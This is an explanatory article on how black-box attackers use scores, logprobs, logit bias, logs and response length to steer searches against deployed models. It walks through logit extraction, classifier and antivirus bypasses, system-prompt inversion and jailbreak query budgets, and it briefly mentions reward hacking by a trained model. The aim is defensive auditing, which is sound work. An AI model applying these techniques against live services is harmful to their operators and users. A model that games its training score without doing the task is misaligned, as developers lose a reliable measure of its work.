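# Scores, log-probabilities and debugging outputs as signals for black-box attacks on deployed models

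## How a returned score lets an attacker search

A black-box attack on a machine-learning model is an attack by someone who can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its parameters, code or training data. The public has only this kind of access to most commercial models. A company runs the model on its own machines, customers reach it through an API (an interface that other programs call over a network), and the company decides what each response contains. The response often includes more than the answer. A spam filter may return a probability along with its verdict, a language model may return the probability of each word it wrote, and a server that rejects a request may return an error message giving the reason. Developers include these extras mostly for debugging and quality control, but an attacker can use them to guide a search for an input that makes the system do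 what its operator wanted to prevent.

Security researchers call any opaque endpoint that takes inputs and returns outputs an "oracle" (SpecterOps, *Learning Machine Learning Part 3*, 2022, a security firm's tutorial). Let g(x) be how close an input x comes to the attacker's goal, a quantity the attacker cannot see. An output O is an *optimisation oracle*, a narrower term, for that goal if comparing O(x) with O(x′) lets the attacker guess, more often than chance would, which input has the higher g. The output need not be numeric or accurate. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker can steer a search without a score by asking the model itself which of two inputs is closer to the goal. The operator need not have intended the output to be read either, so response time qualifies if it varies with g. The formal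 analysis of an API in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker learns nothing beyond the returned value, which excludes timing. That simplification is fair in a proof, but someone reviewing a live service cannot make it.

### The loop

Most attacks that use such an output run the same four steps: propose, score, select and update. The attacker proposes one or more candidate inputs, usually small variations on the best one so far, then sends them and records their scores. The attacker keeps the candidates that scored better and discards the rest. In the update step, the winner becomes the new starting point or, in more elaborate versions, the attacker adjusts the program that generates the candidates. The steps repeat until the attacker reaches the goal or exhausts the *query budget*, the number of requests the attacker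 can make within limits on money, time and the risk of being noticed.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used this loop to break all 12 of the published language-model defences they tested. They find it in attack methods that otherwise have little in common. A genetic algorithm uses the loop, and so does a second language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks. A person also follows it by hand when trying one wording after another and keeping what seems to work.

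### What the attacker can see

The loop's speed depends on what the attacker sees at the scoring step. An attacker with *white-box* access sees everything, including the model's parameters, and can compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. Text is still awkward to search, because words do not change by small amounts. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a well-known gradient-guided method, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total, to tune a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

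NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides black-box attacks on classifiers by what the interface returns. In a *score-based* attack, the attacker receives confidence scores or similar numbers and can estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how much the score changes. In a *decision-based* attack, the attacker receives only the final label, such as "allowed" or "blocked". With this *label-only feedback*, the attacker cannot tell which of two blocked inputs is closer to being allowed. The methods NIST lists therefore find the boundary where the label changes and search along it. Recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

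For language models the scores come in several closely related forms. At each step of writing, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw number, the *logit*. The vocabulary is large: 32,000 tokens for the open model LLaMA and around 100,000 for GPT-4, according to Carlini and colleagues. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits, token i gets the probability

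p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

and the *logprob* is the logarithm of p(i). A logprob of zero means certainty, and the further below zero it falls, the less likely the token.

OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023) includes an example in which a model files a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra under one of four categories. The model chooses "Art" with a logprob of −0.028, or about 97 per cent, while "Sports" has a logprob of −4.278, or about 1.4 per cent. Suppose an attacker who wants the headline filed under "Sports" tries a new wording, and the logprob for "Sports" rises to −3.90, or about 2.0 per cent. The model still answers "Art", but an attacker who can see the logprob knows that the change helped and can build on it.

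OpenAI warns that this kind of confidence measures how certain the model is, not whether it is right. In one of the guide's tests, the model assigned a probability of 99.59 per cent to the claim that an article contained enough information to answer a question it only partly covered. This is a serious defect for a developer who wants to catch errors, but it matters much less to an attacker, who needs the score to reflect the model's behaviour, whether or not the model is right.

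*Loss* measures how far a model's prediction is from a given target; lower is closer. For a target text, the usual loss is the average of its tokens' logprobs with the sign reversed. If "Sports" is the target in the headline example, the loss starts at 4.278 and the new wording lowers it to 3.90. An attacker can therefore compute the loss from any interface that returns logprobs for a text of the attacker's choosing. A fine-tuning service, which trains a copy of a model on a customer's data, may report the loss directly.

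Users can also change settings to get scores that an API would not otherwise return. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model that returned all its logits, but several returned the logprobs of the few most likely tokens and accepted a *logit bias*, which lets a user raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. Raising a token's logit far enough puts it among the tokens whose logprobs the API returns. The team used both features to reconstruct complete sets of logits, from which they recovered the entire final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs afterwards.

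### A detector with 20 inputs

A small example makes the price of the search explicit. Take a hidden detector with 20 numeric inputs. It multiplies each input by a secret weight, adds up the products and a secret constant b, and blocks the request if the total is above zero:

total = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The attacker knows that the detector has this form and can set the inputs freely, but does not know the weights or the constant.

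Suppose first that the service displays the total. The attacker sends a baseline request with every input at zero, and the response is b. A second request sets the first input to 1 and leaves the others at zero. The response is b + w₁, so subtracting b gives w₁. Nineteen more requests of the same kind give the remaining weights, so the attacker recovers all 21 unknowns with 21 queries. The attacker can then work offline, without sending requests that someone might notice, to calculate the easiest way to bring any blocked request below the threshold. Lowd and Meek (2005) show in *Adversarial Learning* that if the difficulty of each change is proportional to its size, the easiest way is to alter only one input, the one with the most weight per unit of difficulty.

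Now suppose that the service displays only "blocked" or "allowed". The attacker starts from an allowed request whose total, unknown to the attacker, is −6. Raising the third input by 16 gets the request blocked, so the answer flips somewhere between 0 and 16. The attacker tries 8 (blocked), then 4 (blocked), then 2 (allowed), and each answer halves the interval that contains the flip. After ten halvings, the attacker has an interval around 3 that is 16/1,024, or about 0.016, wide. The same procedure on the seventh input finds a flip at 12. Both changes cover the same unknown distance to the threshold, so 3 × w₃ = 12 × w₇, and the third input weighs four times as much as the seventh.

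Ten queries for each of 20 inputs makes 200. The attacker first uses another query or two per input to learn whether to raise or lower it and to check that the answer flips within the range. These queries locate each flip to about one part in a thousand of the range searched, which gives the attacker every weight up to scale. An attacker who only wants to get past the detector does not need the scale, because doubling all the weights and the constant would not change any answer.

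Hiding the score has increased the number of queries an attacker needs about tenfold, but the search still succeeds. The increase arises because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, while a score displayed to one part in 1,024 carries ten. At the minimum price Google set in 2016 for queries to a customer's model, 50 cents per thousand, the attack would cost about one cent with the score and ten cents without it.

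That figure comes from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which reports the same comparison on real classifiers. The targets included logistic regressions, which compute a weighted sum like the toy's and then convert it into a probability. With scores, the attacker reverses that conversion and solves the resulting equations, which took 41 queries on average. With labels only, a copy that agreed with the target on more than 99 per cent of inputs took 827 queries, about 20 times as many, and a more accurate copy took about 2,050, 50 times as many. The toy needs fewer queries partly because it stops at ten halvings, and every further halving adds a query per input. For neural networks and for classifiers with more than two classes, the label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as the score-based ones. A factor of 100 may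 well decide whether an attack is practical where each query costs dollars or risks a closed account. On Amazon's service, where the paper's score-based attacks cost between 3 and 15 cents, it would have added a few dollars.

The example favors the attacker, because solving for the weights requires a known structure and a manageable number of unknowns. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that such equation-solving takes one to four queries per parameter and requires knowing the architecture. Nobody will recover a language model with billions of parameters this way. An attacker facing one usually uses the loop to search for a single unwanted output instead, which is a much smaller problem.

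### Older attacks of the same kind

Cryptographers met the problem first. Bleichenbacher (1998), in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, attacked servers that decrypted an incoming message, checked its format, and returned an error if the format was wrong, which revealed one bit. An attacker could send the server altered versions of an intercepted encrypted message, and each version that passed the check narrowed the range of numbers the original could be. In the last phase, every success cut the range roughly in half, as in the toy example. Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack would need about a million queries for a typical key, and in tests it took between 300,000 and 2 million. Making the error messages identical would not always have helped, because a server that rejected some messages at once and others only after checking a signature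 leaked the same bit through its response time. Hal Finney examined three servers and told Bleichenbacher that only one had error messages that leaked nothing. TLS 1.3, a later version of the protocol that secures web traffic, removed the leak by dropping this use of RSA, as *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022) recounts.

Vaudenay (2002), in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding*, did the same with padding, the filler that brings a message up to a fixed length before encryption. A reply that distinguishes valid padding from invalid lets an attacker work out an eight-byte block one byte at a time. Each byte takes 128 guesses on average, so a block takes 1,024. Without this partial feedback, the attacker would have to guess the whole block at once, from 256⁸ possibilities, or about 18 billion billion. Vaudenay also considered IPSEC, a protocol under which the receiver silently discards a bad message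 and records it in a log. He thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker could still learn whether the padding was valid, either from the silence or from an auditor's reaction to the log. The TLS of the time was harder to exploit because it closed the session at the first padding error, so one wrong guess ended the attack on that session.

Lowd and Meek carried the idea over to machine learning. Their attacker sends messages to a test account behind a spam filter and notes which ones the filter blocks. Since a word is either in a message or not, the attacker cannot search by halving an interval. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The attacker does not need to decide this, because one message that gets through with few changes is enough, and their algorithm guarantees one with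 at most twice the minimum number of changes. They simulated the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median run took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and on the list of words the attacker drew from, and the worst took about 6.5 million. Depending on the filter, between a sixth and somewhat more than a quarter of runs never found a first word that affected the verdict. These figures would deter a spammer who has to send every test message through a real account, but perhaps not one with an automated pipeline.

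### Leaks, surrogate models and reward hacking

An optimisation oracle differs from a plain leak, in which the attacker reads the secret directly off the response. Bleichenbacher drew the contrast with a device that returns the complete decryption of whatever anyone sends it. Cryptographers had often treated attacks that needed such a device as theoretical, since few operators would offer one. A reviewer can catch a plain leak by reading a single response, but has to compare responses to spot an optimisation oracle, because each one looks harmless on its own. Some interfaces offer both. Tramèr and colleagues found that BigML, a service hosting decision trees, accepted queries with some inputs left blank and returned a list of fields showing which input the tree would examine next. They used this leak to speed up a search, reducing the number of queries for one tree, built from tax data, from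 101,057 to 29,609.

Some attacks hardly need the target's outputs. The attacker searches on a *surrogate model*, a stand-in for the target to which the attacker has full white-box access, and then tries the result on the real system. This sometimes works because different models tend to make similar mistakes. NIST distinguishes surrogates that the attacker trains on the target's answers, which still require queries, from collections of models that the attacker assembles without querying the target. Changing the target's outputs cannot stop an attacker who uses the second kind, but that attacker gets no sign of progress until the final attempt. In one failed attempt, SpecterOps used a detector of disguised PowerShell scripts to label 3,000 samples, trained surrogates on the labels, and altered scripts until a surrogate rated them clean, but the detector still flagged them. SpecterOps then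 used probabilities instead of labels, reasoning that they carry more information about the target.

Reward hacking involves the same loop, but the searcher is the model being trained rather than an outsider with an account. A developer scores the model's attempts and reinforces those that score well, and the model learns behaviour that earns a high score without doing the task. The developer cannot solve this by hiding the score, because training depends on it, and so has to fix the scoring itself.

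## Listing everything a system returns

A review of an interface starts with a list of every output that someone outside the organisation can see or infer. The documented response fields are easy to identify, but the list should also include error messages, logs, message headers, response times and anything a customer can turn on with an optional setting.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, has two entries that describe what the reviewer is looking for. *Discover AI Model Outputs* covers outputs, such as class scores, that the system does not need in order to work and that the operator did not intend users to see. These outputs appear in logs and API responses. *AI-Enabled Product or Service* covers attackers who reach the model only through a product that contains it. The product's logs or metadata reveal some of what the model concluded.

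For each output, the reviewer asks what it varies with and whether the querier chooses the input. An output that never changes, or changes only with server load, cannot help anyone tell which of two inputs is closer to a goal. To check, the reviewer can send the same request several times, note how much the output changes, and then alter one part of the request. The querier's control over the input matters because the search loop needs a score for each variation, such as a score attached to each message rather than a monthly total over all customers. The querier need not be a customer, since anyone can choose the text of an email that a company's filter will score.

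| Output | Where an outsider may find it | What it may vary with |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Response field, dashboard | How certain the model is of each possible verdict |
| Logprobs | Optional response field | The probability of each token |
| Error text | Rejected requests | Which check failed, and how far the request got |
| Verbose log | Installed software, support console | Internal scores, and which component decided |
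| Message header | Delivered, forwarded or returned mail | The filter's score for that message |
| Explanation | Response field, "why was this blocked?" page | Which parts of the input mattered most |
| Usage counter | Response field, billing page | Tokens read and written, including any the user does not see |
| Response length | The answer itself | How long the model kept writing |
| Response time | Any clock | How much work the request caused |

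To fill in such a table, the reviewer has to supplement the documentation by capturing real responses with every optional setting turned on and by provoking each kind of failure. It helps to repeat this as a stranger, a paying customer, someone who corresponds with a customer, and someone with an installed copy of the product. Software on a customer's machine can expose information that no response contains. In one case in the catalogue, the security company Kaspersky looked at detectors that compute a file's *features* (the measurements a model bases its verdict on) on the user's computer and send them to a server. Its researchers attacked one of the company's own models knowing only the features, and most of the malware files they altered escaped detection.

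MITRE also advises operators to log the inputs and outputs of deployed models, because the logs help them detect attacks. Listing a log in the inventory is therefore a reason to find out who can read it, not a reason to log less.

### Scores in email headers

Proofpoint sells Email Protection, a filter for companies' incoming mail. In 2019 researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security noticed that the filter wrote its scores into each message's headers, the lines of technical information that mail programs usually hide. Normally only the recipient's side would see the scores. But when a message went to an address that did not exist, a mail server behind the filter could return it to the sender with the new headers included. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) attributes the leak to these bounce messages.

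The researchers sent many emails through the filter and collected the several scores it returned for each. They used simple correlation to pick the score that best reflected the filter's overall rating of an email. It usually ran from 1 to 999, and higher meant safer. They trained a surrogate model on the emails and scores, then studied it offline to learn what raised or lowered a score. According to MITRE, they could then write malicious emails that scored well on the real filter and got past it. NIST's vulnerability entry, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), describes the same sequence but lists the flaw under "Incorrect Comparison", so a reviewer who searches the database by category for exposed information will miss it.

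Proofpoint recommended that customers turn on recipient verification, which stops mail for non-existent addresses before another server can bounce it. This keeps attackers from getting scores through bounces but leaves the scores in every message that the filter delivers. Customers could also choose to stop the filter from adding the header. The company said that customers mostly used the header to see scores in other systems, and that removing it would not make the product less effective.

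Proofpoint rated the flaw as low severity, 3.7 out of 10, partly because the score that the researchers modelled was an interim one, which the product did not use directly to block spam. This is a weak defence, because an interim score is still useful to an attacker if it tends to rise and fall with the verdict. Proofpoint's other reasons are stronger. It updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its model in real time and separately for each recipient. A surrogate trained on last week's scores may therefore be out of date, and scores collected through one address may not apply to another. Neither Proofpoint nor MITRE gives a success rate, so it is hard to tell how much these measures would have hindered an attacker.

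### A score in a verbose log

CylancePROTECT is an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify program files as malicious or benign. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it had found a way to bypass it. Its report, *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), describes starting with verbose logging, a setting that makes a program record its operations in detail. The log included a score for each file. By testing malicious and benign files, the researchers worked out that the scale ran from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most benign. A copy of a well-known hacking tool with one byte changed scored −852.

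An attacker who wanted scores from Proofpoint's filter had to send mail through a live system. Skylight ran the antivirus product on its own computers, where it could score as many files as it liked with little chance of the vendor noticing.

The product came with its encrypted model and the key, and the researchers took the program apart until they found the function that computed the score. For the same file it returned −0.852764, which matched the −852 in the log and was good evidence that they had the right function. They could then call it directly. They learned that the model turned each file into 7,000 features and then into a single number, that a second mechanism could override the result, and that some features were much easier to manipulate than the rest. One fixed alteration, which they could apply to almost any program, raised the hacking tool's score from −852 to 999. It got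 all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 past the detector, and close to 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384.

MITRE gives the log a bigger role in the attack than Skylight Cyber does. In MITRE's version, the researchers used the logged scores to work out which attributes helped or hurt a file, and got past the detector because the second mechanism overrode the first. Skylight's researchers write that they learned about the features by reading the code. They considered attacking the second mechanism and judged it unlikely to work, although they did get a hint from it about where the main model was biased. If their account is right, removing the score from the log would have slowed them down and taken away a convenient check, but would not have stopped them.

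BlackBerry, which owned Cylance, changed how the product scored files and did not try to hide the score. BlackBerry (2019) announced that it had fixed its cloud-based scoring and would update installed copies within days. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a US body that tracks software flaws, dates the patch to 21 July, three days after Skylight's announcement. The patch added tampering checks to the component that reads files and enabled the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight. Cylance also removed the features easiest to manipulate.

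The parties disagreed about how serious the flaw was and whether it had been fixed. Cylance reported that the bypass succeeded 50 per cent of the time in its own tests, while CERT Coordination Center had received a figure of about 85 per cent. Cylance also declared the flaw fully remediated. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) denies that the bypass was universal and says the company asked a testing firm, SE Labs, to examine the latest version. On 7 September Skylight wrote that the method still worked on the home edition and that it could not check the business edition. CERT thought that an attacker would need little effort at either success rate. It expected the patch to stop the published method, but thought that the remaining features would "almost certainly" allow others.

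When a vendor ships a model to its customers, a determined customer can obtain the score even if no screen or log displays it, so the inventory has to include the installed files.

### Response length as a score

The length of an answer belongs on the list because an attacker can use it as a score. Users need the whole answer, and anyone can count the words in it. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used that count as the only score in an automated search for requests that make a language model write for as long as possible. Such an attack aims to cause denial of service. A language model performs a full round of computation for every token it writes, so a few extremely long answers can tie up hardware that other customers are waiting for.

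The attack needs only an ordinary API account, without confidence scores or logprobs. The team tried it on eight models, capped answers at 4,096 tokens, and counted an answer of more than about 4,000 tokens as a success. The search succeeded within 10,000 tokens on four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and took up to 100,000 on the other four. At mid-2025 prices, the tokens cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1, 10 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 cents for the OpenAI model.

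It is less certain how much of this success comes from the length signal. A budget of 10,000 tokens covers two answers of the maximum length and some short ones, which leaves the search few comparisons to learn from. The team compared its method with four others, but none of them was the same search with random numbers in place of the lengths. There is some indirect evidence that feedback from the target matters. Hard, open-ended questions, which an attacker can write without any feedback, produced long answers from some models but not from others. Requests found for one model also worked poorly on most unrelated models, whose answers usually stayed below 800 tokens. They worked much better on models fine-tuned on the same data. An attacker would therefore usually have to measure answers from the target itself or from a closely related model.

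Li and colleagues tested the damage on servers they had permission to overload. On a machine with four consumer graphics cards, sending ten requests a minute exhausted the memory after about 80. In the worst cases, throughput fell to 1 per cent of normal. They did not stress any commercial service, and a large provider with far more hardware might cope better. They notified every model's provider in October 2025.

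Operators can't hide the length of an answer from the person who reads it, so defences have to limit the effect of long answers on the service. A cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference in the tests. A cap of 128 kept the service stable, but few customers would accept answers that short. With a detector that cut off repetitive text, the service still collapsed after a few dozen requests. The most effective measure was a scheduler that generated a fixed number of tokens for each request and then sent the request to the back of the queue. But it also slowed legitimate long answers, and attackers with several accounts could still congest the queue.

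The usage counter also needs its own row, because it may reveal the length of reasoning that a service charges for but does not display.

### Settings that reveal more together

A reviewer who rates each row of the inventory separately can approve two settings that are risky together. For example, before 2024 the OpenAI API returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, and it let users add a bias of between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Five logprobs cover a tiny fraction of the vocabulary, and a bias returns no number by itself, but a user who combined the two settings could read the logprob of any token. Carlini and colleagues used this combination to reconstruct complete sets of logits.

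The logprob is not yet the logit, because the bias has distorted it. The team removes the distortion by comparing two tokens in the same response. Let R be a reference token that is already at the top and i the token of interest, with logits z_R and z_i. The user adds a bias B to token i only. The API then returns the logprobs

y_R = z_R − log S

y_i = z_i + B − log S

where S is the sum in the denominator of the softmax formula. The user cannot compute S, since it depends on every token in the vocabulary, but it is the same in both lines. Subtracting one line from the other eliminates it:

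z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

(The paper prints the last term with a minus sign, but its own definition of y gives a plus.)

Suppose that z_R = 5, z_i = 2 and B = 10. The bias raises token i's logit from 2 to 12, well above the reference token's. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the API returns logprobs of −7.0009 for R and −0.0009 for i. Subtracting the second from the first gives −7, and adding the bias gives 3, which equals z_R − z_i. If the other tokens had more probability, both logprobs would be lower by the same amount and the result would still be 3. The user learns only the differences between logits, but these are enough to determine the probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

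The reference token takes up one of the five places in each response, so each query yields four new logits (0.25 queries per logit). Recovering the complete set for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 queries. The team also tested interfaces that offer less information. In the table, precision is the number of bits on which the recovered logits agree with the true ones; 23 bits corresponds to about one part in 8 million.

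| What the interface offers | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias and the top five logprobs | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Logit bias of 0 or −1 only, and the top logprob | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Logit bias without logprobs, simplest method | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Logit bias without logprobs, most precise method | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Without logprobs, the attacker sees only which token the model writes. The simplest method adjusts the bias on one token and narrows down the point at which the model switches to it by repeated halving, as with the hidden detector's labels. Testing several tokens at once reduces the number of queries to 3.7. Removing logprobs therefore means the attack needs about 15 times as many queries and is somewhat less precise, but an attacker with logit bias can still carry it out. The second row describes an interface that Carlini and colleagues considered stricter than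 any provider would build, and it still leaked a rough value for each logit.

OpenAI's API once had an option called echo, which repeated the user's prompt in the response. Combined with the logprobs option, it gave users the probability of every token in text they had written. In 2023 OpenAI stopped accepting both options in one request but still allowed each separately.

An interface with ten optional settings has 45 pairs, few enough to check by hand. For each pair, the reviewer can ask whether one setting lets the user choose what the other measures. For example, logit bias lets the user choose which token logprobs measures, and echo lets the user choose which text it measures.

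### Why one layer can be recovered

Complete sets of logits reveal something about the model itself because of how the final layer computes them. The model first summarises the text so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. The final layer then multiplies the hidden state by a fixed table of weights to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the larger LLaMA models, it has up to 8,192 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

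Imagine a model with a hidden state of two numbers, p and q, and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its logits are

p × (1, 0, 2, 1) + q × (0, 1, 1, 3)

and the attacker sees neither the hidden state nor the weights. One prompt happens to produce p = 2 and q = 1, which gives the logits (2, 1, 5, 5). Another produces p = 1 and q = 3, which gives (1, 3, 5, 10). A third produces p = 3 and q = 4, and the logits are (3, 4, 10, 15), the sum of the first two sets. Every further prompt will also give some mixture of those two. However many responses the attacker collects, only two of them are independent, and so the hidden state must have two numbers. The two independent responses are themselves mixtures of the two columns of weights. The attacker has therefore recovered the final layer except for one unknown, the two-by-two table that would unmix them.

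Real models work the same way on a larger scale. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, the number of independent responses rose with each query until it reached 2,048 and then stopped. Rounding errors keep the contribution of each further direction from being exactly zero, so the team looked for a sharp drop instead. This gave the hidden size to within one for five of the six open models tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method returned 757 instead of the specified 768, and inspection showed that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

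With OpenAI's permission, the team ran the attack on commercial models. Recovering the final layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage, and OpenAI confirmed that the hidden-state sizes, 1,024 and 2,048, were correct. The team also measured the hidden-state sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, but withheld the results at OpenAI's request. It estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not do so. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces in ways consistent with the paper's proposals, which include refusing requests that combine logit bias with logprobs.

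The damage from the stolen layer itself seems small. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers beneath.

This attack extracts information by measurement, without searching for a better input. In the version with logprobs, the attacker can plan the queries in advance. But the same measurement supplies the score that a search needs. In the example of the tennis champion headline, the attacker could follow the logprob of "Sports" because it was among the few that the API returned. With logit bias, an attacker can follow a token that ranks 50,000th and use its logprob to guide a search long before the token has any real chance of appearing.

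### Recovering a hidden prompt

Logprobs can also expose text that the operator did not mean to show. Many services put a system message, a set of hidden instructions, before the user's input. These instructions affect the probability of every token in the answer, so the logprobs contain information about them. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained a second language model to reconstruct the hidden prompt from the logprobs.

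Their method relies on the same property of the final layer. Because the logits are mixtures of a limited number of columns, about as many logprobs as there are numbers in the hidden state contain the same information as the full set. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that means around 4,600 logprobs for each token of the answer, instead of 100,277. This reduction makes it practical to collect logprobs over many tokens, which matters because some parts of a prompt affect only the later parts of an answer. On a set of requests to Llama 2 Chat for computer code, the team recovered 3 per cent of the prompts word for word using logprobs from a single token, and 60 per cent using logprobs from 32 tokens. The best earlier method recovered 17 per cent. An inventory entry should therefore state how many tokens of each answer come with logprobs and for how many alternatives, not just that the system returns logprobs.

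The success rate depends heavily on the prompts and the model. For a set of conversational requests to Llama 2 Chat, it was 13 per cent at best. For the newer Llama 3 Instruct, it was about 22 per cent on code and 5 per cent on conversation, which Nazir and colleagues tentatively attribute to more thorough safety and instruction training. The team could run these open models itself, and it trained the inverter on answers to 2 million known prompts. Collecting that many answers with their logprobs from a commercial API would be expensive and conspicuous. However, the team proposes a way to adapt a trained inverter to a new target without further training, so an attacker might not have to repeat the collection for every model.

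## Measuring how much an output helps an attacker

An operator usually can't remove every output in a full inventory without annoying customers, so the reviewer needs to know which would help an attacker most. One way to find out is to attack the system with and without each output and compare the results.

The reviewer first sets a goal and a query budget. The reviewer should be able to check whether the goal was met without relying on the output under test, for example by checking whether a filter delivered a message. The budget should match the number of queries a real attacker could make. The reviewer then runs the same search on the same cases under several conditions. The table gives invented results for 100 cases, with up to 500 queries per case.

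| Run | What guides the search | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Nothing; the reviewer sends only the starting input | 20 |
| Random-signal control | Random numbers in place of the output | 35 |
| Real output | The output | 80 |
| Stronger search, random-signal control | Random numbers in place of the output | 45 |
| Stronger search, real output | The output | 97 |

The search succeeded 80 times with the real output and 35 times with random numbers, so the output contributed 45 successes. Comparing the 80 with the 20 successes from no search would have given a contribution of 60, but 15 of those came from trying many inputs. With the stronger search, the contribution is 52. The reviewer should plan around the stronger search, since a real attacker can use it.

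The *random-signal control* changes only the numbers that the search uses to choose between candidates. It keeps the starting inputs, the way of proposing changes and the number of queries. It also keeps the check for success after every query, because an attacker without a score would still notice when an attack worked. Suppose each candidate has a probability p of succeeding by luck, independently of the others. A search that makes n attempts then succeeds at least once with probability

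1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt by the control attacker, who doesn't see the output, succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 39 per cent when p is one in a thousand and 99 per cent when p is one in a hundred. In the second case, the control already succeeds almost every time, so no output can look useful unless the reviewer sets a harder goal or allows fewer attempts.

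The random numbers should have the same spread as the real scores, which the reviewer can get by shuffling the scores from the real run. Otherwise, a search that accepts every change scoring above some threshold might accept far more changes than it did with the real scores, and the comparison would partly measure that difference. The control can also underestimate how much an output helps if another output duplicates it. If a filter puts its score in both the response and a message header, a search that reads both will work almost as well when the reviewer randomises only one. The reviewer has to randomise both to measure how much the score helps.

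Detecting a small difference in success rate takes many test cases. With 100 cases per run, two success rates near 50 per cent can easily differ by ten percentage points through chance alone. *Fun-tuning* (2025), which attacked Google's Gemini models through their fine-tuning service, used a control of this kind to show that the training loss was guiding the search.

### Starting inputs and false successes

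The run with no search matters because a good starting input can account for much of an attack's success. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, tried to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct write 574 harmful strings word for word. They guided the search with logprobs, obtained by combining the API's top-five list with logit bias, and used a small open model to shortlist candidates. With a budget of 20 cents per string, the attack succeeded on 86 per cent of the strings. The starting prompt alone produced 28 per cent, so a reviewer who skipped the run with no search would wrongly credit the logprobs with those successes too.

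A bad starting input can instead make an output seem less useful to an attacker than it is. When the team started from random text instead, the search succeeded on only 2 of 20 strings. A reviewer who had tested only random starts might have concluded that the logprobs were nearly harmless. OpenAI made the attack much more expensive in March 2024 by stopping logit bias from affecting which logprobs the API returned.

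A classifier's ordinary mistakes can also inflate the count. The same team attacked OpenAI's moderation service, a free classifier that returns a flag and a score for each category of harmful content. Without an attack, the service failed to flag 34 per cent of the strings. After 320 queries guided by the scores, it failed to flag between 84 and 91 per cent, depending on how much text the attacker could add. The attack therefore worked on roughly 75 to 87 per cent of the strings that the service would otherwise have flagged. This is still a high rate, but the reviewer should report it separately from the service's existing errors.

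An attack that works once may fail when repeated, and some apparent successes are not real. When Hayase and colleagues retried the prompts that had worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, about 90 per cent worked again, because the model's answers varied slightly even between identical requests. Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, a defence against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model reads so that the model follows them instead of the user's. Their automated attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which exploited a tendency of language models and revealed little about the defence. The team checked all its attacks by hand to exclude such cases. A reviewer should likewise count how often the attack reached its goal, regardless of the score.

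One can compare how many queries an attacker needs to succeed, instead of how often the attacker succeeds within a fixed number of queries. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) predicts that the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the number of bits of information each response reveals. Experiments on seven language models closely matched this prediction. Showing the attacker the model's reasoning or its logits added about half a bit per query. It also reduced the median number of queries for a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training, from thousands to tens.

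If the inverse rule holds exactly, an extra half a bit can cut the number of queries a hundredfold only if the plain answer revealed about 0.005 bits. A small leak can matter a great deal when the rest of the response reveals almost nothing. But the theory gives the minimum number of queries any attacker would need. A real attack may use little of the leaked information, so a reviewer who infers the leakage from the query count of one attack can badly underestimate it.

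### Image classifiers

Image classifiers provide the clearest evidence of how much different outputs help an attacker. An attacker can change pixels, unlike words, by tiny amounts. Success is also easy to define, as making the classifier mislabel an image without changing the image by more than a fixed amount. Researchers have also tested many attacks on the same public networks, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Three attacks from 2017 to 2020 show how an attacker can use scores or labels to find a direction in which to change the image.

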